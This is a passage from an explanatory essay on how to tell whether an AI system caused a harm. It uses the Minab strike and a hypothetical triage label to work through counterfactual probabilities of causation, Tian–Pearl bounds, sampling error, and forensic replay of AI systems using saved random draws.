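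According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played. He added that this use did not violate the company's policies because a human makes the final decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes a human made the final decision.

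Software can be a but-for cause of harm even when a human makes the final decision. The doctor in the triage case makes the final decision, but the label still causes the death if he follows it and the disease is treatable. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed, but knowing this does not help much, because a system can work as its designers intended with an outdated record and still put a school on a target list.

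Much of the missing evidence probably exists. Egypt Independent reported that investigators submitted findings in April to US Central Command, which ran the campaign. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. More than 120 House Democrats had asked in March what part Maven and other AI tools played in identifying the site, and the Pentagon had not answered publicly. In a July letter published by his office (2026), Senator Kaine asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after a warning. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and according to O'Connor, the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

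Even full disclosure might not show whether the strike would have happened without the software. It could show what Maven recommended, whether anyone saw a warning, how long the human review took and whether anyone used Claude on this target. But planners working by hand might have chosen the compound too, because the databases already listed it as a military site. Or the work might have taken hours instead of minutes, and in that time someone might have looked at a commercial satellite image and seen the playground.

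Attributing harm also requires choosing a baseline. A critic of Maven might compare the strike with a campaign planned without AI, while a critic of its design might compare it with a campaign planned using a version of Maven that flags outdated records. The two comparisons could easily give different answers. If officials did ignore repeated warnings, as CNN's sources say, another warning from Maven might not have changed the outcome, even if planning without Maven would have spared the school.

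Some questions about the strike could be addressed without these answers. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Torpey, the mission based this on the failure to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective. That basis does not depend on whether the target came from software.

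### Two models that fit the same trial

Even with every record released, nobody can observe the same patient under both labels. Suppose, setting ethics aside, that a hospital runs a randomised trial in which it tosses a coin to label each of 2,000 patients low-risk or high-risk. Half of the patients in each group die. Because the coin makes the groups comparable, the trial shows that the label's average effect on deaths is zero.

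The data do not show what the label did to any particular patient, because two very different mixtures of the four possible kinds of patient produce the same results.

| Kind of patient | With a low-risk label | With a high-risk label | Share in model A | Share in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies regardless | Dies | Dies | 50% | 0% |
| Survives regardless | Survives | Survives | 50% | 0% |
| Killed by the low-risk label | Dies | Survives | 0% | 50% |
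| Saved by the low-risk label | Survives | Dies | 0% | 50% |

In model A, the label affects nobody. A patient who died after a low-risk label would have died anyway, so PN is 0. In model B, the low-risk label kills half of the patients and saves the other half, perhaps by sparing them a fatal hospital infection or an unnecessary operation. Every patient who died after a low-risk label would have lived with a high-risk one, so PN is 1.

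PN can also fall between these values. If 20% of patients belong to each of the first two kinds and 30% to each of the last two, half still die in each group. Of every 100 patients labelled low-risk, 50 die, and the label caused 30 of those deaths, so PN is 0.6.

A larger trial would not help. With two million patients, the hospital could be almost certain that the death rate is 50% in each group, but both models already predict that. To tell the models apart, it would need to know how the entries in the two label columns are paired, and it can observe only one entry per patient. It cannot repeat the experiment on a patient who has died. Even when a second attempt is possible, as with a headache, it would involve a different headache on a different day.

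A trial that recorded more about each patient might help, although a larger one would not. Suppose model B is true and a blood test separates the patients whom the label kills from those it saves. Among patients with one test result, everyone labelled low-risk would die and everyone labelled high-risk would live, and among the others the reverse would happen. This pattern would rule out model A and show what the label did to any patient whose test result the hospital had on file. But if the hospital tried a hundred tests and found no such pattern, model B could still be true, because the patients might differ in something nobody measured.

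An assumption can also settle the question when the data cannot. If we assume monotonicity, which here means that a low-risk label never saves anyone, we can rule out model B. The label then cannot have killed anyone either, because those deaths would have raised the death rate in the low-risk group, so PN is 0. The trial gives no reason to believe this assumption, but doctors who know how patients die in hospital might have one. They would probably find it hard to believe that a low-risk label saves half of all patients. If they cannot rule out that it saves a few, they can still say that PN is small. When the death rates differ between the groups, the data alone may also narrow the range of PN.

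The same gap appears in litigation over medicines. Dawid and colleagues discuss Mediator, a French diabetes drug that many people took to lose weight. A study of more than a million diabetic patients, far more than most hospitals will ever have data on for a triage tool, found that those who took Mediator were hospitalized with valvular heart disease about three times as often as those who did not. Dawid and colleagues imagine a woman with this disease who sues the manufacturer, and an expert who testifies for her that the drug can cause it. They argue that even perfect evidence for that general claim would bear only very indirectly on whether the drug caused her illness.

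### Whether the question has an answer

There is also a dispute about whether an untestable counterfactual has a true answer. The statistician Philip Dawid is the best-known sceptic. He and his colleagues give the example of Ann, who takes aspirin for a headache. Once she has taken it, we can find out whether her headache goes away, but there is "no way I could ever observe" whether it would have gone away without the aspirin. Their paper concludes that answers to such questions tend to rest on "arbitrary and untestable assumptions", and that a question about the cause of a single effect may have no well-determined answer.

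The objection is strongest against claims about how the same person would fare both with and without a treatment. A trial can measure how many people recover with aspirin and how many recover without it, but no trial can test whether those who recover without it would also have recovered with it. Models A and B differ only in claims of this kind, so someone who thinks a scientific claim must be testable will find it hard to see what could make one model right and the other wrong.

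Judea Pearl's reply is that a causal model gives such claims a definite meaning. As Tian and Pearl explain, solving the equations twice for the same context, with and without the action, gives both outcomes. Because every context has a probability, so does every pair of outcomes, even though nobody can observe both. PN then takes three steps:

1. Start with a probability for each context and update it on what actually happened.
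2. Replace the equation for the action with the alternative.
3. Add up the updated probabilities of the contexts in which the harm no longer occurs.

Suppose 70% of the doctors on duty follow the label, 10% would discharge the patient regardless of the label, and 20% would admit her regardless. Suppose also that 80% of patients wrongly labelled low-risk have a treatable disease, whichever doctor they see. Our patient went home, which rules out the doctors who would have admitted her regardless and leaves possibilities with a total probability of 80%. A high-risk label would have saved her only if her doctor follows labels and her disease was treatable. The probability of that combination was 70% of 80%, or 56%, before we took into account that she went home. Afterwards it is 56/80, so PN is 70%.

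This addresses the objection that the question is meaningless, but it does not make the answer knowable. The calculation needed a percentage for each kind of doctor, and data on labels and deaths alone might fit many other percentages. Tian and Pearl accept that probabilities of causation are generally not identifiable from frequency data, even without confounding, and they derive ranges instead. Dawid and colleagues also derive ranges, adopting the notation of R₀ and R₁ despite their doubts. In practice, the two sides give an investigator similar advice about statistical evidence.

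They differ more over evidence about mechanisms. Someone who shares Pearl's view has a reason to study how the doctor makes decisions and how the disease kills, because each finding can rule out models that fit the statistics. This is more promising for software than for headaches, since engineers can read the program's code and sometimes run it again, but the doctor's part of the model is much harder to check.

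### When the outcome is a matter of chance

In Models A and B, each patient's outcome under each label is fixed in advance, but this may not be true of real patients. In a third model, every patient has a 50% chance of dying under either label, and nothing about the patient determines the result. This model fits the trial data as well as the other two do.

In 1989, the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland analysed the probability of causation for cases like this, in which a person has a risk of disease rather than a predetermined outcome. Even knowing the patient's exact risk under each label does not determine PN, because PN also depends on how her outcome under one label relates to her outcome under the other.

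We can represent her luck as a random number between 0 and 100, with death if it falls below her percentage risk, which is 50% with either label. If the same number applies under both labels, her death with a low-risk label means she would also have died with a high-risk one. If a high-risk label means a new random number, she would have had a 50% chance of surviving. The outcomes could even be reversed, so that the numbers that mean death with a low-risk label mean survival with a high-risk one. The table gives PN for this patient, and for another whose risk of death is 90% with a low-risk label and 30% with a high-risk one.

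| Luck under the two labels | Risk of 50% with either label | Risk of 90% with low-risk label, 30% with high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0% | 67% |
| Separate | 50% | 70% |
| Reversed | 100% | 78% |

The choice matters little for the second patient, because the label changed her risk so much, but it matters much more for the first. Tian and Pearl note that their formula can handle intrinsic chance by using the probability of the outcome that remains once the context is fixed. That amounts to assuming separate luck, and it gives a PN of 50% for a label that did not change the patient's risk. A family told only the 50% would be badly misled. When outcomes truly depend on chance, it is better to report the risks with and without the label, because their meaning does not depend on how luck works.

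Many AI systems choose their outputs partly at random, but the random numbers usually aren't true chance. They come from a program that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. If someone saved the seed, investigators can in principle recover the draw like any other missing fact.

With people, it is harder to tell whether there is a fact about what they would have done. Suppose records show that a doctor follows seven out of ten low-risk labels. He may have reasons he never writes down, such as how a patient looks or whether she has someone at home to care for her. If so, there may be a fact about what he would have done with a high-risk label, and an interview soon after the patient's death might recover some of it. If he simply wavers, there may be no such fact, and the hospital can establish at most how likely he was to admit her.

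## Bounds on the probability that the action was the cause

Data can limit the probability that an action caused a harm even when they can't identify the counterfactual. In the hypothetical trial where half of the patients died with either label, the probability of necessity (PN) could be anything from 0 to 1, but other death rates or a second source of data often narrow that range. A hospital may then be able to tell a family that the label more likely than not caused the death, even if it can't give an exact probability.

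### Three probabilities of causation

Let X = 1 mean that a patient received the low-risk label and X = 0 that she received a high-risk one. Let Y = 1 mean that she died and Y = 0 that she survived. Every patient also has two possible outcomes: Y₁, her outcome with the low-risk label, and Y₀, her outcome with a high-risk one. In these symbols, the probability of necessity is PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). Tian and Pearl define two related probabilities, which amount to the following:

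- The probability of sufficiency is PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). Among patients who received a high-risk label and survived, it is the share who would have died with a low-risk one.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is PNS = P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0). Among all patients, it is the share who would die with the low-risk label and live with a high-risk one.

The dead patient's family wants to know PN. PS matters more to someone deciding whether to expose new people to the action. One equation connects the three:

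PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) × PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) × PS

It holds because a patient who would die with the label and live without it either received the label and died or did not receive it and lived.

### Deriving the bounds

Suppose a hospital has two sources of data on patients whose symptoms put them on the border between low and high risk. One is a trial in which a coin toss decides the label. In the trial, 3.0% of patients labeled low-risk die, compared with 2.0% of those labeled high-risk. The other is the hospital's records of routine use, where the software decides the label and half of the patients are labeled low-risk. Of every 1,000 patients in these records, 12 are labeled low-risk and die, and 15 are labeled high-risk and die.

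There are four kinds of patient, as in the earlier trial, and patients of each kind may or may not receive the label. This makes eight groups of unknown size. The table uses a letter for the number of patients in each group per 1,000 in routine use.

| Kind of patient | Received the low-risk label | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Dies regardless | a (died) | e (died) |
| Killed by the label | b (died) | f (survived) |
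| Saved by the label | c (survived) | g (died) |
| Survives regardless | d (survived) | h (survived) |

The routine records supply four equations and the trial supplies two:

- a + b = 12, the patients who received the label and died
- c + d = 488, those who received it and survived
- e + g = 15, those who did not receive it and died
- f + h = 485, those who did not receive it and survived
- a + b + e + f = 30, the deaths if everybody received the label
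- a + c + e + g = 20, the deaths if nobody did

PN is b/12, PS is f/485 and PNS is (b + f)/1,000. Six equations cannot determine eight unknowns, but they do limit them.

If nobody received the label, 20 of the 1,000 patients would die. Fifteen of those deaths are among patients who went without it, so the other five are among patients who received it (a + c = 5). Twelve patients who received the label died, and at most five of them would have died without it. The label therefore caused at least seven of the twelve deaths, and PN is at least 7/12, or 0.58. PN can be as high as 1, because the label might have saved all five of the patients who would have died without it.

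PS can be bounded the same way. If every patient received the label, 30 would die. Of these, 12 are among the patients who did receive it, so the other 18 must be among those who did not. At most 15 of the 18 died without the label, so between 3 and 18 of the 485 survivors in that group would have died with it. PS therefore lies between about 0.006 and 0.037, and PNS lies between 0.010 and 0.030.

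Write r₁ for the death rate in the trial with the label and r₀ for the rate without it. The general formulas, which people now call the Tian–Pearl bounds, are:

- PN is at least [P(death) − r₀] / P(label, death), or 0 if that is negative.
- PN is at most [1 − r₀ − P(no label, survival)] / P(label, death), or 1 if that is greater than 1.
- PS is at least [r₁ − P(death)] / P(no label, survival), or 0 if that is negative.
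- PS is at most [r₁ − P(label, death)] / P(no label, survival), or 1 if that is greater than 1.

Narrowing these bounds requires further assumptions, because at each end of the range some population fits all the data. PN is 0.58 when a = 5, b = 7, c = 0 and d = 488, and it is 1 when a = 0, b = 12, c = 5 and d = 483. Any blend of the two populations also satisfies the equations, so every value in between is possible. Tian and Pearl obtained the formulas by linear programming, a method that finds the largest and smallest values of a quantity under constraints like these six equations.

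In this example, the label was probably necessary for a death that followed it, but it is hardly ever sufficient to cause one, because most borderline patients would survive either label. The family has a fairly strong case, even though almost all the patients the software mislabels survive.

The derivation assumes that the trial and the records cover the same kind of patient. Comparing deaths in the two sometimes shows that they don't. If the trial had found a death rate of 1.4% without the label, only 14 patients in 1,000 should die when nobody receives it, but in the records, 15 in 1,000 went without it and died. This could happen if the trial recruited healthier patients than the hospital usually sees.

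### The trial alone and the 1 − 1/RR rule

Without the routine records, the trial would put no limit on PN for an ordinary hospital patient, because it does not show which patients the software labels low-risk. To bound PN from the trial alone, we have to assume exogeneity, meaning that patients with and without the label had the same underlying risks. The coin toss ensures this for patients in the trial, apart from chance differences.

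Of every 1,000 trial patients who receive the label, 30 die. About 20 of the same 1,000 would have died without it. Even if all 20 are among the 30, the label caused the other ten deaths, so PN is at least 1/3. In symbols:

PN ≥ (r₁ − r₀) / r₁ = 1 − 1/RR

RR is the relative risk, the rate of harm with the action divided by the rate without it. Here it is 1.5. A relative risk above 2 puts PN above one half, which is why courts have often used that threshold as a criterion.

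But a relative risk below 2 does not put PN below one half. The relative risk is 1.5 in the triage trial and 0.8 in the routine records, which alone would suggest that the label protects patients, but PN for a routine patient is at least 0.58. The two sources together imply that only 1% of the patients whom the software labels low-risk would have died without the label, compared with 3% of the rest. The software gives the label mostly to healthier patients, so their disease is less likely to explain a death among them.

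Suppose that another label halves the death rate, from 2% to 1%, and that exogeneity holds. PN can then be anything from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the label saves ten patients in every 1,000 and the ten who still die would have died anyway, and 1 if the label saves 20 and kills ten others.

### A drug that looks nearly harmless

Tian and Pearl give an invented example in which the two sources together imply that PN is 1. In it, Mr. A chose to take a drug to relieve symptoms and died, and the manufacturer is being sued.

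| | Deaths per 1,000 with the drug | Deaths per 1,000 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 16 | 14 |
| People choosing for themselves | 2 | 28 |

The manufacturer can point out that the trial found only a small increase in deaths. If we apply the 1 − 1/RR rule to the trial, we get a probability of causation of just 12.5%. Outside the trial, people who choose the drug die far less often than people who don't.

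In a group of 2,000 people outside the trial, half chose the drug. The trial's death rate of 1.4% without the drug implies that 28 of the 2,000 would have died if none had taken it. Among the 1,000 who avoided the drug, 28 died, which accounts for all of those deaths, so nobody who chose it would have died without it. The drug therefore killed both users who died, one of whom might be Mr. A. The trial could not show that terminally ill patients avoid this drug when they have a choice.

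A small change in the trial's results can overturn such a conclusion. If the trial had found 15 deaths per 1,000 without the drug instead of 14, we would expect 30 deaths among the 2,000. Both users who died might then have died anyway, and the lower bound on PN would fall from 1 to 0. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that they contrived the numbers and that the conclusion is certain only if we ignore sampling error.

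### When can we assume that the action never prevents harm?

Monotonicity is the assumption that the action never prevents the harm. In the triage example, this means that c and g are both 0, so PN is exactly 7/12 and PS is exactly 3/485, the lowest values the data allow. If exogeneity also holds, PN equals 1 − 1/RR, because everyone who would die without the label would also die with it.

| Data | Assumptions | PN in the triage example |
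|---|---|---|
| Routine records | None | 0 to 1 |
| Trial | None | 0 to 1 |
| Trial | Exogeneity | 0.33 to 1 |
| Trial | Exogeneity and monotonicity | 0.33 |
| Both | None | 0.58 to 1 |
| Both | Monotonicity | 0.58 |

The fourth row is precise but wrong for a routine patient, because exogeneity fails in routine use. Comparing the two sources shows this, since 3.0% of labeled patients die in the trial but only 2.4% die when the software chooses whom to label.

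Whether monotonicity is credible depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a high-risk label, doctors might accept that a low-risk label rarely saves anyone. If the baseline is no AI advice, monotonicity is a poor assumption, since hospitals buy triage software expecting it to save some patients whom doctors would miss. Advice that is right for some patients and wrong for others will usually help the first group and hurt some of the second.

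Data can sometimes refute monotonicity. If the label never saves anyone, the overall death rate in routine use must lie between the two rates in the trial. The triage data pass this test, because the routine rate of 2.7% lies between 2.0% and 3.0%. A routine rate of 1.5% would have shown that the label saves some people, because it is below the 2.0% rate when nobody receives the label. But passing the test doesn't prove monotonicity, since the same data also fit a population in which the label saves five patients per 1,000. *Personalized and Situation-Specific Decision Making* (Mueller, 2025) charts the possible trial results and shows that a trial can guarantee monotonicity only at the extremes, which for the label would mean that nobody dies without it or everybody dies with it.

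No experiment can close this gap, because that would require observing the same person both with and without the action. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) examines this problem in a system that gives a human expert a short list of possible answers and requires the expert to choose from it. Such lists can raise average accuracy, but an expert who would have found the right answer alone will fail if the list omits it.

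What about cases where the list does include the right answer? The paper considers two assumptions:

- For the same expert and the same case, shortening the list without removing the right answer never turns a success into a failure. The list then harms only the cases in which the expert succeeds alone and the list omits the answer. Nobody can test this, because an expert cannot meet the same case for the first time twice.
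- Shortening the list in this way never lowers the probability of success. Researchers can test this by giving different lists to different experts. But it yields only bounds on the harm, because the list may rescue some experts while misleading up to the same number of others.

Suppose that in 4% of cases the expert succeeds alone but the list omits the answer, and in 15% the expert fails alone but the list contains it. The harm rate is exactly 4% under the untestable assumption, and between 4% and 19% under the testable one. Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm when they applied their method to real predictions from two human-subject studies.

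An investigator can relax monotonicity without dropping it entirely. In the triage example b = 7 + c, so each patient per 1,000 who received the label and was saved by it adds 1/12 to PN. If doctors are confident that there is at most one such patient per 1,000, PN lies between 0.58 and 0.67. PN rises with the number of patients the label saves because the trial fixes the net effect, so each extra life saved implies an extra death caused by the label.

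### Narrowing the range with more information

Facts recorded before the action can raise the lower bound a good deal. Suppose a blood test divides the trial patients into two equal groups with the following death rates.

| Group | With the label | Without the label | Lower bound on PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 5% | 1% | 0.80 |
| Negative test | 1% | 3% | 0 |
| All patients | 3% | 2% | 0.33 |

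Of 1,000 patients who receive the label, 30 die, 25 with a positive test and 5 with a negative one. The label caused at least 20 of the deaths in the positive group and may have caused none in the negative group. The lower bound for a trial patient whose test result is unknown therefore rises from 1/3 to 20/30, or 2/3. The test also shows that monotonicity is false, because the label saves some patients in the negative group.

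Facts about an intermediate step between the action and the harm, which statisticians call a mediator, can lower the upper bound. In the triage case, the mediator is the discharge. Suppose doctors in the trial send home 900 of 1,000 patients with the low-risk label and 600 of 1,000 with the high-risk label, and that deaths occur only at home, 30 in the first group and 20 in the second.

With high-risk labels, doctors would have admitted 400 of the first 1,000 patients. So of the 900 they sent home, between 300 and 400 would have been admitted. If the label can cause death only by getting a patient sent home, and if a doctor's response to the label is unrelated to whether the patient would survive at home, PN lies between 300/900 and 400/900. The upper bound falls from 1 to 0.44, so under these assumptions the label was probably not the cause.

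The 0.44 figure depends heavily on that last condition. Doctors who are about to overrule a label may have noticed that the patient looks ill, in which case the condition fails. I would want to know how the doctors made their decisions before relying on the figure.

Until recently, methods for using such facts mostly required a complete causal diagram, which shows every relevant variable and what affects what. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) removes that requirement. It uses the same kind of optimisation that produced the original bounds and adds a constraint for each thing the investigator knows. For example, a hospital might have one dataset that records age and another that records blood pressure, but none that records both. It can still use the two datasets, provided that the label affects neither age nor blood pressure. The method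 also handles actions and outcomes with more than two values. When it includes a mediator, it adds independence assumptions like the one about the doctors, so part of the extra precision comes from those assumptions and not from data.

Some disputes are about how an action caused harm as well as whether it did. A plaintiff might complain that the label harmed her mother by getting her sent home, not by slowing her tests. For cases where both the mediating event and the harm occurred, *Mediated probabilities of causation* (Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky, 2024) splits the probability of causation into a part that runs through the mediator and a part that does not. One of the paper's examples is the claim that Harvard's admissions officers gave Asian American applicants worse personality ratings and rejected them for that reason. The split needs stronger assumptions than PN itself, including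 one that even a randomised experiment cannot guarantee.

### Harms of degree and several causes

The bounds so far treat harm as a yes-or-no event, but many harms come in amounts, such as days in intensive care or money lost. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a general PN with two thresholds. In triage, this could be the probability that a patient who spent at least ten days in intensive care after a low-risk label would have spent fewer than three with a high-risk one. When the thresholds differ, monotonicity is no longer enough to determine this probability, because it implies that the low-risk label did not shorten the patient's stay but not how much the label lengthened it.

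As an alternative, the paper assumes positive dependence, which means that people who would do badly with the action also tend to do badly without it. The paper applies this assumption to records of 4,642 births in Pennsylvania. Assuming only that there is no confounding, between 6.3% and 14.3% of the babies who weighed at least 3,000 grams and whose mothers did not smoke would have weighed less than 2,500 grams if their mothers had smoked. Positive dependence lowers the upper bound to 9.7%, and monotonicity lowers it to 8.8%.

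Positive dependence is easier to believe than monotonicity, but it barely narrows the bounds on PN for rare yes-or-no harms. In the triage trial, it would lower the upper bound only from 1 to 0.98.

Harms often have more than one cause, and calculating PN separately for each cause does not divide responsibility between them. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, use lung cancer rates of 0.12% for workers with neither exposure, 0.95% for those who only smoked, 0.67% for those exposed only to asbestos and 4.51% for those with both exposures. If monotonicity holds and there is no confounding, PN for a worker with both exposures and lung cancer is 85% for smoking and 79% for asbestos. The two values add up to 164% because most of these cancers required both exposures and so count toward both PNs.

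The paper therefore starts from a rule for dividing responsibility. The rule assigns all of it to an exposure if only that one was active, and half to each if both were active, whether they were needed together or each was enough. It assigns none to either if the cancer would have occurred anyway. Averaged over the possible mechanisms, the shares are 51.8% for smoking, 45.6% for asbestos and 2.7% for background risk. These shares are exact even though the data do not determine how common each mechanism is. Other rules can give a range, such as one that treats workplace exposure as more blameworthy and assigns asbestos between 56.2% and 57.4%.

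The data do not determine which rule to use, and Luo and colleagues leave that choice to others. Their method also assumes that neither cause affects the other, so it could suit a case where two separate AI tools each contributed to a death, but not one where a doctor followed a label.

### Sampling error near a threshold

Everything so far treats the rates as exact, but real studies estimate them. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many people that takes. Estimating the bounds on PNS to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes 1,921 people in the trial and 1,921 in the routine records, compared with 6,147 in each under an earlier method. In the paper's simulations, a few hundred were often enough.

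An error margin of 0.05 is encouraging for common outcomes but too wide to be useful for rare ones. In the triage example, PNS lies between 0.010 and 0.030, so that margin is wider than the whole range. PN is even harder to estimate because its formula divides by the probability of receiving the label and dying, which is only 0.012, and this magnifies every error about 80 times.

With 1,921 patients in each study, the hospital would expect only about 19 deaths among the trial patients who did not receive the label. Five more deaths would lower the lower bound on PN from 0.58 to about 0.17, and five fewer would raise it to 1. Differences of that size often arise by chance. Applying the method of Cheng and colleagues to this example gives a standard error of about 0.45 for the lower bound, so the estimate of 0.58 is nearly useless.

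To be confident that PN exceeds one half, the hospital would need roughly 215,000 patients in each study to shrink the margin of error to the gap between the bound of 0.58 and 0.50. Even then, about half of such pairs of studies would fail by chance to show that PN exceeds one half. If the bound were 0.95, far fewer patients would be enough. A hospital should therefore report the margin of error along with the bound, especially when the bound is close to a threshold used to make a decision.

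### The harm that an AI system expects

The same mathematics can bound an AI system's own estimate of the harm its decisions do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who sees a system's decisions and their results but not its internal workings. They represent the system's beliefs by a causal model that accounts for its behaviour, and assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the setting where the observer watched the system. The expected harm of a decision is the probability, under this model, that the decision will turn out badly and a default decision would have turned out well.

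The expected harm is a probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), so an observer can bound it without examining the system's internals. It is at least the amount by which the default's success rate exceeds the decision's, and at most the default's success rate or the decision's failure rate, whichever is smaller. The theorem printed in the paper gives a different expression, apparently by mistake, since these bounds follow from the paper's own definition of harm. If 98% of patients survive with the default high-risk label and 97% with a low-risk label, the expected harm from the low-risk label is between 1% and 3%.

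By contrast, Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can never show whether a system's decisions are fair according to its own predictions, meaning that a person from another group would have fared the same. The result on harm concerns what a system could predict, so it is more relevant to blame than to whether a particular label caused a particular death. It also assumes that the system predicts effects correctly, which a triage system trained only to copy past labels might not do.

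### Choosing the reference group

A PN calculated from data is always the PN of a group. To estimate the PN for one person, Rubinstein and colleagues estimate it for people who share her recorded characteristics, and they acknowledge that moving from the group to the individual is difficult.

The choice of group can change the verdict. The lower bound on PN is 0.33 for a patient who died in the triage trial and 0.58 for one who died in routine use. Among trial patients, it is 0.80 for those with a positive blood test and 0 for those with a negative one. A family and a software developer could each choose a group that favours their side and calculate the bound correctly.

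Tian and Pearl make a similar point about Mr. B, who has survived without the drug that killed Mr. A and is now thinking of taking it. Of the people who chose the drug, 0.2% died, compared with 1.6% of those who took it in the trial. Neither figure is Mr. B's risk, because neither study examined people who had gone without the drug and survived. Their risk of dying if they took it is PS, which lies between 0.2% and 3.1%.

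In principle, the right group for the triage patient is everyone who matches her in everything the hospital recorded before the label appeared. But each added characteristic leaves fewer deaths to count, and with enough characteristics she is the only member of the group. An investigator has to stop adding them before then, and preferably use only characteristics that doctors chose for medical reasons before anyone calculated the bounds.

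## What logs and replay can establish

Bounds on the probability of necessity (PN) describe groups because nobody can observe the same patient with both labels. But if engineers kept the triage program, its settings and the patient's data, they can rerun the program with one thing changed and see whether the label changes. They cannot rerun the patient's disease, or the doctor's decision now that the doctor knows the patient died. Replay can therefore establish what the system would have done, but not how people and the outside world would have responded.

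### Running the system again

Suppose the triage system has three parts. A language model summarizes the nurse's notes, a risk model turns the summary and the vital signs into a score, and a short program turns the score into a label. The nurse wrote that the patient had fainted twice, but the summary left this out. To find out whether the omission caused the low-risk label, an investigator can:

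1. restore the versions of all three parts that ran that day, with the same settings and data;
2. run them unchanged and check that the same summary and label come out;
3. add the fainting to the summary and leave everything before it alone;
4. run the risk model and the labeling program on the corrected summary.

If the second step gives a different result from the original, the investigator hasn't fully restored the system, and that difference might also explain the result of the fourth step. If the second step reproduces the original result and the corrected summary produces a high-risk label, the omission was a but-for cause of the label.

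Whether the omission was a but-for cause of the death still depends on the doctor and the disease. In the earlier calculation with three kinds of doctor, PN for the label was 70%. If the omission certainly caused the label, PN for the omission is also 70%.

An agent that keeps acting after its error is harder to replay, because its later steps depend on replies from other people and systems. The investigator can reuse the recorded replies only while the agent sends the same messages as before. If the corrected agent writes to the hospital ward instead of the outpatient clinic, the log has no reply from the ward, and the investigator has to simulate one.

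Exact replay requires the same model weights, random seeds and tool versions, and sometimes more. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) describe a system for investigating accidents involving AI agents and robots. They run replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server. A server that handles several requests together may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, so the results no longer match exactly.

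Many companies use a model that runs on someone else's servers, so they cannot control all of this and can only run the model many times and count the results. Suppose the low-risk label appears in 90% of runs with the incomplete summary and 20% with the complete one. These rates do not show what the model would have done that day with the complete summary. But the investigator chose which summary to use in each run, so there is no confounding, and the usual bounds put PN for the omission as a cause of the label between 78% and 89%. If the model's randomness is unrelated to the doctor and the disease, PN for the omission as a cause of the death lies between 54% and 62%.

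Those figures ignore sampling error. For hosted models, Du and Chen report a cause only if removing it lowers the rate of harm by more than a chosen margin plus an allowance for chance. With n runs of each kind and an accepted error probability of α, the allowance is

2 × √(ln(4/α) / 2n).

For α = 5%, this is about 30 percentage points with 100 runs of each kind, 9 with 1,000 and 3 with 10,000. Confirming a small effect therefore takes many runs.

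Another difficulty with agents is that the same system can take very different paths through the same task, as *ReCast* (2026) notes. Du and Chen therefore also report how closely the replayed actions match the recorded ones. A poor match suggests that the replayed system is no longer the one that caused the harm, perhaps because the provider has updated it.

### Reusing the original random draws

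A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network assigns a probability to every possible token, and a program called a sampler uses random numbers to pick one according to those probabilities. An ordinary rerun uses new random numbers. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a method that changes one token and reuses the original random numbers for the rest of the text.

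Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every token, which takes little memory. When they replay an answer from partway through, they give each remaining position the draw it originally had. Restarting from the same seed would misalign the draws, because the model receives the first part of its old answer as input instead of generating it.

They also have to specify how a draw selects a token, because different samplers can have identical probabilities but imply different counterfactuals. Suppose a model picks a label with the following probabilities, and it originally picked "medium".

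| Label | Original probability | Probability after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 35% |
| Medium | 30% | 35% |
| High | 40% | 30% |

One kind of sampler lays the labels end to end on a line from 0 to 100 and picks a random point. A point at 32 originally fell in the stretch for "medium", from 30 to 60, but after the correction it falls in the stretch for "low", from 0 to 35. The label stays "medium" with the sampler Chatzi and colleagues use, Gumbel-max, which adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each option's probability and chooses the option with the largest total.

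The reason is counterfactual stability, which means that another option can replace the original only if the correction multiplied its probability by a larger factor than the original's. Here the correction multiplied the probabilities of "low" and "medium" by the same factor and made "high" less likely.

If the triage system used a Gumbel-max sampler and someone saved the draws, stability is a fact about the program. Otherwise it is an assumption that the system's outputs cannot test. When there are only two options, stability amounts to assuming the same luck with and without the action, which gives the lowest possible PN, or 78% in the example of the two summaries. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the Gumbel-max method always makes the token that was originally drawn more likely in the counterfactual. An investigator who adopts the method without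 knowing the real sampler therefore leans toward concluding that the system would have done the same thing anyway.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to infer the random draws from the text when nobody saved them. Many sets of draws could have produced the same text, so the result is a range of possible counterfactuals.

Chatzi and colleagues tested their method on two small open models. They took the answers to 2,000 prompts and made two altered versions of each, each with a single token changed. The text that followed stayed closer to the original when they reused the random draws than when they made new ones. But small changes could still have large effects. In one story, Captain Lyra finds a treasure and realizes she has lost everyone she loved. When the researchers changed her name to Maeve and reused the draws, the story began the same way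 but ended with her reunited with her lost love.

When an investigator replays the triage case, adding "fainted twice" to the summary might change the label because of the new wording rather than the medical fact. The investigator should try several phrasings of the fact, as well as some edits that ought not to affect the label.

### How Audita assigns responsibility

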